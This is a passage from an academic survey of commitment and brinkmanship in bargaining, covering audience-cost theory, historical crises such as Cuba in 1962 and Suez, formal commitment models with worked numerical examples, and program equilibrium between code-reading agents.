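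War is possible because some relevant facts are private. The second leader might secretly expect to lose only 6 in a war, and would then be locked in after five weeks. The first leader, unaware of this, may hold on into the sixth week, hoping for a retreat that can no longer happen. Delay helps in the model because bluffing leaders would want to leave early, while retreat would do them little harm, so each further week of confrontation is evidence that a leader is willing to fight. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) describes the danger that both sides may be locked in before the crisis has shown which is more resolved.

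*Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev, 2012) reduces the theory to five premises. Backing down must carry a cost beyond the loss of the disputed stakes, that cost must rise with escalation, and it must be able to grow until war is preferable. The threatener must have no other means of coercion, and the threat must not make conceding costlier for the opponent. The last premise is doubtful, since a public ultimatum may humiliate a government that would have given way in private. If the ultimatum raises the opponent's cost of yielding from 1 to more than 10, the opponent will fight.

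In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will harm them only if they back down, such as making a public threat. They sink costs when they spend something they cannot recover whatever happens next, such as the money for a military build-up.

With the payoffs used here, a penalty of more than 9 for backing down makes retreat worse than war and so works as a commitment. Spending 2 in advance does not, because it raises the loss from yielding to 3 and the loss from war to 12, leaving the difference at 9. The spending can still reveal how much a government cares, because a government that values victory at only 1 would not spend 2 on it. Tying hands loses less if it works, since a leader whose opponent yields never incurs the penalty. If the opponent stands firm, though, a leader who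 has only spent in advance can still retreat.

### Cuba in 1962

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret. According to Snyder and Borghard, he expected President John F. Kennedy to keep quiet about any discovery until after the November congressional elections, by which time the missiles would be operational and too dangerous to attack. Khrushchev was in effect trying to commit before Kennedy could react, but American reconnaissance found the missiles in October.

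Kennedy had already made a public threat. On 4 September, after a Republican senator publicised rumours of missile deployments, he warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba. The warning came too late to change Khrushchev's mind. On 16 October, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said the United States didn't care. Since he had said it would not accept the missiles, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks.

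This looks like an audience cost, but it is unclear whether Kennedy was thinking of voters, allies or the Soviet Union. He also still had a choice, despite what he had said. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out at the same meeting that the government had said that it would act but not how.

On 22 October, Kennedy demanded on television that the Soviet Union withdraw the missiles, and announced a naval blockade as a first step. The demand was clear, but the penalty for refusing it was unspecified. Kennedy could tighten the blockade, lift it or follow it with an attack. Snyder and Borghard classify this as a "problematic" threat, Glenn Snyder and Diesing's term for one whose maker does not know what he will do if it fails.

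The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, saw that the Soviets might also commit themselves. He feared that their foreign minister would announce the missiles just before the broadcast, which would commit Moscow to keeping them, so he suggested making a quick statement first.

Khrushchev eventually agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly, though not in a formal treaty, that the United States would not invade Cuba. He also promised secretly to remove obsolete American missiles from Turkey. He had been willing to make that trade but thought a public deal would make his allies see him as an unreliable protector. The secret promise gave Khrushchev something in return for retreating and spared Kennedy most of the damage of a visible concession. One of Khrushchev's aides recalled that nobody in Moscow had realised that publicity about Turkey would cause trouble for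 the White House.

The leaders kept their options open, but their forces' actions nearly committed them to fight. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without authorisation from Moscow, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed that the United States would attack the anti-aircraft site if a plane was shot down, but Kennedy held off. On the same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. If the planned response to the loss of a U-2 had been automatic, the Soviet officers' decision to fire would have set off an American attack.

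Both leaders apparently preferred an embarrassing retreat to nuclear war, so the crisis had the payoffs of Chicken. Neither made the irrevocable move called "commit" in the commitment game. Voters did not know that Kennedy had agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey. His approval rating rose from 60% before the crisis to 76% just after it, which suggests that they did not hold the rest of the compromise against him.

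### Do voters punish empty threats?

Audience costs are hard to observe because leaders try to avoid them. A leader who expects high costs won't back down, so there is no punishment to record. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) that some researchers have therefore called these costs the "dark matter" of political science.

Survey experiments avoid the problem that leaders choose when to make threats, because they randomly assign respondents to versions of a hypothetical crisis. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) presented the first direct evidence of this kind. Some respondents read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about a president who threatened to intervene and then did not. The difference in approval between the groups measures the audience cost. Tomz found audience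 costs under a wide range of conditions, and they grew with the level of escalation. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, lost credibility or incompetence.

Tomz's finding shows that backing down carries a penalty, but a threat commits a president only if the penalty is large enough to make retreat worse than war. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager (2024) and coauthor Lynn Vavreck object that Tomz did not compare the penalty with the losses from war. They ran two survey experiments on representative samples, measuring presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. In the running example, a penalty of 3 for backing down would show up clearly in a survey like Tomz's, but the president would still lose only 4 by retreating, compared with 10 by fighting.

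The comparison between staying out and making an empty threat also combines two possible reasons for disapproval, the threat itself and the failure to carry it out. The course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* describe Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger's criticism (2016) that the treatment is "double-barreled". Some respondents may dislike the threat itself, and would have disapproved even if the president had carried it out. These voters may prefer backing down to following through, so their disapproval does not commit the president to carrying out the threat.

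Snyder and Borghard surveyed real crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state, and chose those that should have been easiest to explain with the theory. The clearest evidence for it would be a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for not carrying out a threat to use force. They found no clear case of this.

The Suez crisis of 1956 came close to a direct test. Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain and France gave it 12 hours to withdraw its forces and let their troops occupy positions along the canal. Egypt refused. The British and French attacked but stopped within days, after the United States threatened to cut off financial support to Britain. Early in November, 44% of British respondents thought military action was wrong and 37% approved of it. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden,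 had handled the crisis. In December, 53% thought that accepting the ceasefire had been right, and 34% wanted the operation to have continued. Eden resigned in January on health grounds, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

In this case public accountability may even have weakened the threat. An adviser to the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, later wrote that Nasser watched films of an anti-war rally in London and then cancelled plans to go into hiding. Nasser apparently paid attention to whether the British public supported a war, not whether it would punish Eden for bluffing.

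President Jimmy Carter suffered politically after he failed to free the American hostages in Iran. In April 1980 he said that military action might be the only step left. A rescue mission failed a week later, and by June 74% of respondents rated his handling of the crisis negatively. But the public had turned against his policy before he made the threat. In March, 60% already wanted stronger action. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that Carter's actions fell short of his threats, although they concede that the polls never asked about this specifically.

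India's border conflict with China, which led to war in 1962, looks more like a case of a leader trapped by his own publicity. In 1959 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published diplomatic letters that aroused anger against China, and he reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up territory. But Snyder and Borghard doubt that he wanted to give any up. He and the public both considered China an aggressor and expected India to win a war, but it lost within weeks. If Snyder and Borghard are right, India's leaders did not see the conflict as Chicken, because they preferred fighting to yielding.

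These cases make it hard to believe that voters regularly punish inconsistency for its own sake. They are less conclusive about whether audience costs exist at all. Snyder and Borghard had to infer people's motives from polls, speeches and newspapers, and a public that wanted war before the threat might also have resented the broken promise.

Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs* (2012) reached a similarly sceptical conclusion from older crises. He argued that democratic leaders prefer not to tie their hands, that opponents ignore such commitments when leaders do make them, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. According to the same course notes, he chose great-power crises that involved a democracy and ended without war. His sample therefore excludes any crisis in which two governments locked themselves in and then fought, which limits what it can show about disaster.

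Slantchev replied that Trachtenberg's first two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if opponents ignore public commitments as worthless, it is puzzling that leaders avoid making them. He also found support for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government suffered serious political damage when it accepted a defeat. In 1878, nationalist opinion led even Russia's autocratic government to refuse concessions until it was close to war with Britain.

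The first part of this reply is not decisive, because a leader may fear punishment at home without a foreign opponent noticing. That is as dangerous as throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken when the other driver doesn't see it. In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu (2012) share the critics' ambivalence about the theory but find neither historical study convincing as evidence against it.

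Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco later estimated audience costs for each country, rather than using democracy as a stand-in for them. They found that higher costs encourage a country to start disputes, because it expects to stand firm and make the opponent back down. Higher costs also discourage others from starting disputes with that country, and on balance the estimates imply that higher costs everywhere would mean more peace. A free press, rules for removing leaders and historical rivalries all affect a country's costs. The estimates depend on a model in which governments understand one another's incentives, an assumption that Khrushchev's conduct in 1962 makes doubtful.

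### Commitments with a way back

States seldom bind themselves completely. Glenn Snyder and Diesing looked in twentieth-century crises for "committing threats", which create a commitment the threatener did not already have, and found none. Leaders mostly warned of unspecified consequences. When they issued a clear ultimatum, they had almost always already decided to fight. Slantchev, who defends the theory's logic, also doubts that leaders can often raise audience costs far enough to make war preferable to retreat.

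In his lecture notes, Slantchev describes the American troops in Western Europe during the Cold War as a trip wire. They were too few to stop a Soviet invasion, but an invader would have had to kill tens of thousands of them, and the United States could then hardly have stayed out of the war. The troops also guarded against what he calls salami tactics, steps each too small to trigger a response, because the Soviet Union could not have got past them without a large attack. The Soviet Union had plenty of time to see this commitment and stay away, whereas the danger in the commitment game comes from commitments that neither side sees in time.

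A commitment game with only two moves, commit and refrain, therefore leaves out most of what governments do. We can add a middle ground by attaching a penalty *k* to backing down from a threat. Suppose both sides have made such threats and then discover that the threats conflict. If both back down, each loses *k*. If only one does, it loses 1 + *k* and the other gains 1. If neither does, each loses 10. The two sides are again playing Chicken, and in the mixed equilibrium each stands firm with probability (1 + *k*)/10.

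| Penalty for backing down | Probability that each side stands firm after a clash | Probability of disaster after a clash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 40% | 16% |
| 6 | 70% | 49% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

With no penalty this is ordinary Chicken, and with a penalty of 9 it is the commitment game, in which a clash always ends in disaster. Most public threats by governments presumably fall between these two cases. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay likewise find in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (2013) that bargaining changes if a government whose offer is refused can make another instead of having to fight, though the effect shrinks as the parties become more patient.

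Being able to back down after making a threat does not necessarily make an encounter safer, because it also makes threats less risky to issue. With a penalty of 3 for backing down, each side loses 3.4 on average after a clash instead of 10. If such a threat still wins against an opponent that has made none, each side makes one about 29% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, compared with 10% when commitments are absolute. Both sides make threats in about 8.7% of encounters, and 16% of those clashes end in disaster, so the overall probability of disaster is about 1.4%, slightly higher than the 1% in the original game. The all-or-nothing model exaggerates how often a clash between governments ends in war, but it may also underestimate how often governments clash.

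## 1982 onwards: When bargainers commit to incompatible demands

Governments usually leave themselves a way to back down because they know how much a clash of commitments would hurt them. But a party can understand the danger and still take the risk. Since the early 1980s, economists have built bargaining models to find out when this would happen. In some models, rational bargainers almost always clash, while in others the power to commit leads directly to agreement.

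### An early chance to commit

Suppose two parties with the running payoffs can bind themselves before they meet. Each either commits early or waits. If only one has committed, the other finds out in time and yields. If both have waited, they play ordinary Chicken, and the mixed equilibrium of that game is worth −0.1 to each. The early stage then has these payoffs:

| | Other party commits early | Other party waits |
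|---|---|---|
| **Commit early** | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| **Wait** | −1, 1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

The early stage is itself a game of Chicken, with a payoff of −0.1 instead of 0 when both wait. If the other party commits early with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 1 − 11*p* for committing early and −0.1 − 0.9*p* for waiting. These are equal when *p* is 1.1/10.1, or about 10.9%.

Both parties therefore commit early, and crash, in about 1.2% of encounters. Both wait in about 79%, and 1% of those encounters end in a crash at the second stage, which adds about 0.8 percentage points. The total risk of a crash rises from 1% to about 2%, and each side's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2. Both would gain if they could jointly abolish the early stage, but a party that visibly gave up only its own chance to commit early would lose 1.

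Further opportunities to commit make a crash more likely. If the parties have five occasions to commit in all, and learn after each whether the other has done so, the risk is about 4.6%, and with ten it is about 7.6%. As the number grows, the risk approaches 10% and each party's expected payoff approaches −1, which it could have had by yielding at the start.

### Choosing how much to demand

Negotiators over a wage or a border choose how much to demand as well as whether to commit, and they rarely know beforehand how hard it will be to back down. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modelled Schelling's argument formally for this situation. Two parties simultaneously decide whether to attempt a commitment and, if so, how much to demand. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each party learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much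 the other would lose. Each then either accepts the other's offer or sticks to its own demand, and if both stick, the result is an impasse.

When the parties choose their demands, they know only how likely the cost of backing down is to be high or low. A union leader, for example, can't be sure before the talks whether the members will forgive a retreat. Crawford first let these costs take any value in a range, but that version proved too hard to solve, so he concentrated on costs that are either zero or prohibitive.

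Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (2011) reproduces Crawford's main results in a simpler game over a prize worth 1, where both parties get nothing if they reach an impasse. Let *q* now be the probability that a party's penalty for backing down is high enough to rule it out. If both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what is left.

Suppose that *q* is 40% and parties A and B both plan to demand 0.5, but A considers demanding 0.75 instead. In 16% of cases neither can back down, and A gets nothing. In 24% only B can back down, and A gets 0.75. In another 24% only A can, and it accepts the 0.5 that B has left. In the remaining 36% both back down, and A gets 0.625. A's expected share is therefore 0.525, more than it would get from an even split. Dutta shows that whenever *q* is below 50%, one side can gain by demanding more in this way if the parties would otherwise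 be certain to agree, so every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. In one equilibrium at 40%, both demand 0.7, the talks fail 16% of the time, and each party's expected share is 0.42.

If *q* is 60%, raising the demand from 0.5 to 0.75 yields only 0.40 on average, because there is now a 36% chance that neither party can back down. Commitments that are more likely to hold can therefore be safer. Crawford found that equilibria without impasse typically exist when commitments are likely to hold.

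Such commitments make a peaceful agreement possible but do not guarantee it. In Dutta's version, a dangerous equilibrium exists at every value of *q* between 0 and 1. If *q* is 90%, each party may demand 0.95. The talks then fail 81% of the time, and each party can expect to get less than 0.10.

### When an attempt to commit can fail

Crawford's bargainers each know something that the other does not. According to Miettinen (2022), much of the applied work that followed treated private information as the main source of delay and waste in bargaining. In *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a chapter in the collection *Bargaining* (edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman, 2022), Miettinen reviews models in which commitment causes conflict between parties without private information.

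The starkest of these is by Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. Each party can attempt to commit to a demand, at a small cost. The attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, the party is free to accept any offer. Climate negotiators, for instance, might base a public demand on their country's low emissions, then be free to drop it when new measurements show that the emissions are high. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that if attempts can fail, only one outcome remains after repeatedly removing every strategy that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does. In that outcome, conflict occurs with probability *q*².

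If two uncommitted parties would split the prize evenly, committing to half or less brings no advantage over staying flexible and has a cost, so no party does it. Any two demands for more than half are incompatible, so asking for 60% is no safer than asking for everything. A party that attempts to commit should therefore ask for everything. Attempting this is better than staying flexible, even against an opponent who is attempting the same, so both parties attempt it. Since the attempts succeed or fail independently, both succeed with probability *q* × *q*.

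A simplified case illustrates the last step. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and each party can either try to commit to demanding all of it or stay flexible. Attempts succeed 80% of the time, and their cost is negligible. If both attempts fail, the parties split the prize evenly.

- If the other party stays flexible, attempting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and staying flexible yields 0.5.
- If the other party attempts, attempting yields 0.16 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.18, and staying flexible yields 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

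Attempting to commit is the dominant choice, as testifying is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But when both sides attempt it, they lose the whole prize 64% of the time, and each side's expected share is 0.18, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed flexible.

The result is different if attempts to commit never fail. Ellingsen and Miettinen find that three outcomes are then possible. In two of them, one party takes everything and the other yields, because attempting to commit against an opponent who is sure to succeed would bring it a small cost and no gain. In the third, conflict is very likely. With the simplified payoffs and a cost of 0.01, each party attempts to commit 98% of the time, and conflict follows in 96% of encounters. A chance of failure removes the two peaceful outcomes, because it gives the party that would have yielded a reason to attempt commitment too.

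### How bad the conflict is

A party that yields to a demand for the whole prize gets nothing, the same as in a conflict, but in Chicken the crash is much worse than yielding. We can restore this difference by adding a further loss for each side when both attempts succeed. At *q* = 80%, attempting against an opponent who also attempts then gives 0.18 minus 64% of the added loss, while staying flexible still gives 0.1. Attempting stops being the dominant choice once the added loss exceeds 0.125, and the game is Chicken again. The table shows the symmetric equilibrium for different losses.

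| Added loss from conflict, each side | How often each side attempts to commit | Probability of conflict | Expected payoff, each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 64% | 0.18 |
| 0.125 | 100% | 64% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 42% | 11% | 0.33 |
| 4.5 | 12.5% | 1% | 0.45 |

Small extra losses from conflict only hurt the parties, because they behave as before. Larger losses make them hold back, which leaves them better off than if conflict had caused no extra loss. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyses a more general bargaining game, in which the probability of conflict also does not consistently rise or fall as the losses grow.

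The bottom row rescales the running example's payoffs from 1, 0, −1 and −10 to 1, 0.5, 0 and −4.5. The risk of a crash is still 1%, as it was when commitments never failed, because the parties make up for the failures by attempting commitment more often (12.5% of the time instead of 10%). Unreliable commitments therefore don't reduce the risk of a crash in the mixed equilibrium. They also don't produce the near-certain conflict that Ellingsen and Miettinen describe, which depends on conflict being hardly worse than defeat. Their result fits a strike, where both sides lose only the gains from a deal, better than it fits a nuclear crisis.

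### Seeing the other side's demand

In these models, each party acts without knowing what the other is doing. Miettinen describes two later papers, by Li (2011) and by Chung and Wood (2019), in which one party sees the other's attempt to commit before making its own, but doesn't need to know whether that attempt succeeded. This gives the first party an incentive to leave the second a share worth protecting, so that the second will not risk a clash.

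In the simplified case, where attempts succeed 80% of the time and conflict adds no further loss, the first party can safely demand up to 87.5% of the prize. At exactly 87.5%, the second party expects 0.2 of the prize whether it stays flexible or attempts to take everything, so a slightly smaller demand is enough to keep it flexible. The first party then expects about 0.8. Even the second party does slightly better than the 0.18 each party gets when both act without knowing the other's choice.

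To avoid conflict, the second party must see exactly how much the first is demanding. Miettinen points out that conflict returns if the second party sees only a noisy reading that any demand could have produced. If it expected a moderate demand, it would dismiss a high reading as error. The first party could then demand more without changing the response, and the second party, foreseeing this, would no longer expect moderation.

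Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, shows that poor observation can cause conflict even if nobody makes a binding commitment. One party, the claimant, takes part of a prize. The other sees an imperfect signal of how much was taken, then accepts the claim or contests it. Contesting destroys the prize for both, but the claimant can take so much that the other party would rather contest the claim than accept it. Wolitzky's examples include China's construction of installations on disputed islands in the South China Sea, whose military purpose may be unclear, and a factory whose emissions a regulator can't measure exactly.

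The responder can't accept every claim, since the claimant would then take more than the responder could tolerate. It also can't contest every claim if there is to be any agreement. In the most peaceful equilibrium, the claimant takes exactly the whole prize, which leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and contesting. The responder accepts if its signal is below a cutoff *s*\* and contests otherwise. Let *F*(*s*|*x*) be the probability of a signal no higher than *s* when the true claim is *x*, and let *F*ₓ be the rate at which this probability changes as the claim grows. The cutoff then satisfies

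*F*(*s*\*|1) + *F*ₓ(*s*\*|1) = 0.

The first term is what the claimant gains from a slightly larger claim when the responder accepts. The second, which is negative, is what the claimant loses because a larger claim is more likely to trigger a fight. At the cutoff the two cancel, so the claimant has no reason to claim more or less than the whole prize.

This condition implies that if observation errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10% of the prize, conflict breaks out about 4.5% of the time. A standard deviation of 20% raises this to about 10%, and one of 50% raises it to about 30%. The claimant would leave the responder a little more to avoid a fight, but it can't credibly show that it has done so. Announcing that a claim is modest doesn't help, because a claimant who had taken everything would say the same.

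These percentages, like the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, depend on an exact balance that real disputants may not reach. Even without that balance, any responder who can't tell a modest claim from a greedy one must either sometimes fight over modest claims or encourage greedy ones.

Repetition helps under some conditions. If both parties see the same signal and it is informative enough, they can agree on a line that must bring a response if crossed, much as Schelling recommended with his trip wires. Wolitzky finds that if only the responder sees the signal, then over a wide range of strategies the responder can't deter the claimant from taking everything, although patient parties can still make fights rare. If contesting a claim starts a permanent conflict, the probability that the parties are in conflict approaches 100% over time.

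When two sides take turns making claims, each does better if the other sees its claims clearly and if it sees the other's claims poorly. Wolitzky gives the example of a company whose skilled lawyers draft clear offers and whose chief executive is too busy to study the replies. Each side therefore has some incentive to stay poorly informed about the other's claims, even though this makes conflict more likely, as Schelling had noted of negotiators who can't be reached.

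### Commitments that lapse

If both attempts to commit succeed in the 2008 model, the parties never reach an agreement. But in most negotiations they can try again once circumstances change. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) added this possibility. In its model, negotiators can bargain for as long as they like. Any commitment may lapse by chance at any time, and the party can then make a new one.

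In the equilibrium of this model, both sides still begin with incompatible demands, then wait until one commitment lapses. The party whose commitment lapsed accepts the other's terms, so the clash delays agreement rather than destroying the whole prize. If each commitment has a 20% chance of lapsing in each round, and the prize loses 5% of its remaining value per round, the wait lasts about 2.8 rounds on average and uses up about 13% of the prize. If the chance of lapsing is only 5%, the wait averages about ten rounds and uses up about 35%.

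Demands are also less extreme than in the 2008 model. A party that is free to settle can wait for the other's commitment to lapse, so the committed party must offer it enough to make waiting unattractive. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse more quickly. Negotiators get a larger share if they are more patient or if their commitments last longer. Each side would therefore like its own commitments to last, although both sides lose when all commitments last longer.

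Conflict disappears if every commitment expires at the end of the round and both parties know whose turn it is to make an offer. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models two parties who can commit simultaneously before each offer, at a small cost that rises with the demand. The proposer gains nothing by committing, because it can wait to see the responder's demand and keep the rest. Only the responder commits, demanding the most that the proposer would concede rather than wait another round, and the two agree at once.

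The responder, who is usually at a disadvantage in such games, does slightly better than the proposer. If a one-round delay reduces the value of an agreement by 10%, the responder gets about 53% of the prize when there are many rounds and the cost of committing is very small. Only one party can gain from committing, so the two never make incompatible commitments.

The number of parties with a veto also matters. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, study groups of three or more where a randomly chosen member proposes a division each round. Beforehand, every member can declare it will reject any offer below a certain level, and each declaration binds with a given probability. If the decision must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium with delay, and the delay grows with the number of members. Equilibria without delay exist only if the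 group is small and declarations are likely to bind. This agrees with Crawford's finding that reliable commitments can be safer than unreliable ones.

If the rules allow the group to leave out even one member, every equilibrium is free of delay. The proposer can exclude whoever demands most, so members compete to keep their demands low enough to be included. Miettinen and Vanberg mention Turkey's public objections in 2022 to admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO, which needs every member's consent to admit a country. Observers read the objections as an attempt to extract concessions. In a commitment game between two parties, both must agree, so neither can be excluded.

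### When a cost of conceding brings agreement

Rohan Dutta makes the strongest case for the opposite view, that the power to commit need not cause any conflict. In the first chapter of his *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012), both parties know from the start what penalty each would face for backing down, and the penalty rises with the amount conceded. They simultaneously demand shares of a prize worth 1. If the demands are incompatible, each party either concedes or sticks to its demand, and if both stick, they get nothing.

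Suppose that each party suffers a penalty of 1 for every unit it gives up from its original demand. One party demands 0.8 and the other 0.5, which is 0.3 too much in total. If the first concedes, it gets 0.5 minus a penalty of 0.3, which leaves it with 0.2 and is better than an impasse. If the second concedes, it gets 0.2 minus a penalty of 0.3, which leaves it with −0.1 and is worse than an impasse. The second party will therefore stick to its demand and the first will give way. By demanding so much, the first party has made retreat unacceptable to the second and so given it the power to commit. The first party would have done better to demand 0.5.

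Each party foresees this, so in equilibrium the demands are compatible and nobody has to concede. With the costs above, each party gets between a third and two-thirds of the prize. If conceding costs the first party 3 per unit and still costs the second 1, the first gets between 60% and 80%. A cost of conceding is still an advantage in bargaining, as Schelling said, but here it affects only how the parties divide the prize.

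Dutta's 2011 paper also considers costs that are uncertain when the parties make their demands and can range from zero to more than the prize is worth. After a clash, both parties learn the two costs almost exactly. If both face the same cost, there is no impasse in equilibrium, however likely high or low costs are. If their costs are independent, the same is true provided that high costs are at least as likely as they would be if all values in the range were equally likely. When low costs are more likely than that, the result does not rule out an impasse.

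*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two parties who can make new demands in the next round if both refuse to concede. Agreement is immediate between what Dutta calls familiar bargainers, who would never stay with a plan if another were better for both. Without this condition, some equilibria involve a finite delay, in which both sides start with extreme demands and moderate them over time. As the costs of conceding grow very large, familiar bargainers settle on a single division, which depends on how patient they are and on the ratio of their costs.

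### Which assumptions make the difference

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, a party's chance of being able to retreat does not depend on what the other side demands. Asking for the whole prize is no more likely to end in conflict than asking for 60%, so a party gains nothing by moderating its demand. In Dutta's models, a larger demand makes conceding worse for the other side, which is then more likely to refuse. This difference explains much of the disagreement between the two sets of results.

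Dutta argues that his assumption is the more natural one. A ruinous penalty for retreat, for example, could force a party to stick to its demand, but it is harder to see why a failed attempt to commit should force a party to give way. If retreat turns out to carry no penalty, the party can still stand firm, and it will if it expects the other to yield. This objection matters when both attempts fail, because each side then wants the other to retreat first. It matters less when only one attempt fails, because the party still free to retreat does best to yield to an opponent who can't.

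The range of possible costs also matters. If retreat costs either nothing or a prohibitive amount, making a slightly smaller demand does little to help the other side back down. Dutta finds that both parties can then end up demanding the whole prize, even if they learn each other's costs and even if those costs are identical. Intermediate costs remove this outcome because a smaller demand can then lead the other side to retreat when it would otherwise have refused. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) gives a stricter condition for agreement. If the parties themselves choose whether to revoke their commitments, and the cost of doing so is known to both and not random, commitments typically affect only how much each party gets.

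Public promises by a union leader or a president are probably closer to Dutta's assumptions, since voters are likely to mind a large concession more than a small one. A device that retaliates automatically is closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's, because it either works or fails regardless of the size of the demand.

Agreement in Dutta's one-round model also depends on each party correctly anticipating the other's demand, and stronger commitments leave less room for error. If conceding costs both parties 9 per unit instead of 1, each gets between about 47% and 53% of the prize in equilibrium. If each mistakenly asks for 55%, a party that concedes gets 0.45 but loses 0.9, so neither concedes and both lose everything. With a cost of 1 per unit, either party could concede after the same mistake and still keep 0.35. The commitment game leaves even less room for error, because each party demands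 the whole prize and cannot choose a smaller share that would let the other retreat.

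## 2004 onwards: Commitments that respond to the other side's commitments

In the models so far, each party commits itself without regard to the other's commitment. But a commitment can also be conditional. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price has committed to a rule that makes its price depend on what the competitor advertises. Two parties in a commitment game could likewise each commit to hold back as long as the other does. Since 2004, theorists have studied what such rules can achieve, often by modelling the parties as computer programs that can read each other's code.

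### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the text of the other, then outputs a move or a set of probabilities over moves. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of the program cooperate with each other, while a player who submits any other program against it faces defection and gets at most the payoff from mutual defection. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the players meet only once.

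The equivalent program for Chicken is "refrain if your text is identical to mine, otherwise commit". Two copies refrain and get 0 each. A player who switches to another program faces a committed opponent and gets −1 by refraining or −10 by committing. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, though it was not one in the original game.

But suppose one programmer writes "otherwise commit" and the other writes "if not, commit". Both want peace, but each program finds that the other's text differs from its own, so both commit and lose 10. The same mismatch does little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players fall back to the mutual defection they would have had without programs. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to submit some version of this program should use it only if more than 90% sure that the texts will match. Otherwise the player does better to refrain unconditionally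 and accept −1.

A milder program would avoid most of this danger. It refrains if the texts match and otherwise commits with 10% probability, as in the mixed equilibrium. A player who deviates then gets −0.1 whether it commits or refrains, which is worse than 0, so two copies remain in equilibrium. If two differently worded versions meet, they crash 1% of the time rather than always. Safe Pareto improvements, a later family of proposals, likewise try to leave the parties no worse off than they would be without the new arrangement.

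### The same intent in different words

Programs with different owners will often differ for harmless reasons. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds, each with an AI system that contains code for its fund's causes. These systems would fail a test for identical text, even if both would otherwise cooperate.

One solution is for a program to look for a proof of how the other program will behave. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot both find the proof and cooperate if the length limit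 is high enough, even though each must prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it. This result does not depend on the payoffs, so in Chicken two such programs would both refrain.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers a simpler method based on simulation. In the version that Conitzer and Oesterheld present, the program cooperates 1% of the time. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two copies play each other, they start a chain of simulations within simulations, but each level has a 1% chance of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain therefore ends after about 100 levels on average, and every program in it copies that cooperative move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs treat two opponents alike if they act alike, so the exact wording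 of the opponent's program matters much less here.

Neither method deals well with an opponent that always commits. In Chicken, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does best to give way to such an opponent. But the proof-seeking program finds no proof that the opponent will show restraint, so it commits, and the simulating program copies the opponent's commitment 99% of the time. A program that gives way to committed opponents would lose only 1, but an opponent who foresaw this would submit a program that always commits. The advantage then goes to whoever commits first, which puts the parties in a commitment race.

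### Almost any bargain can be an equilibrium

Tennenholtz also showed that programs can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, extended the result to outcomes that require the players to coordinate their random choices. They proved that every finite two-player game has a set of conditional commitment devices that can produce, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of expected payoffs that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself. The devices are voluntary, so each player can still choose an ordinary move without committing.

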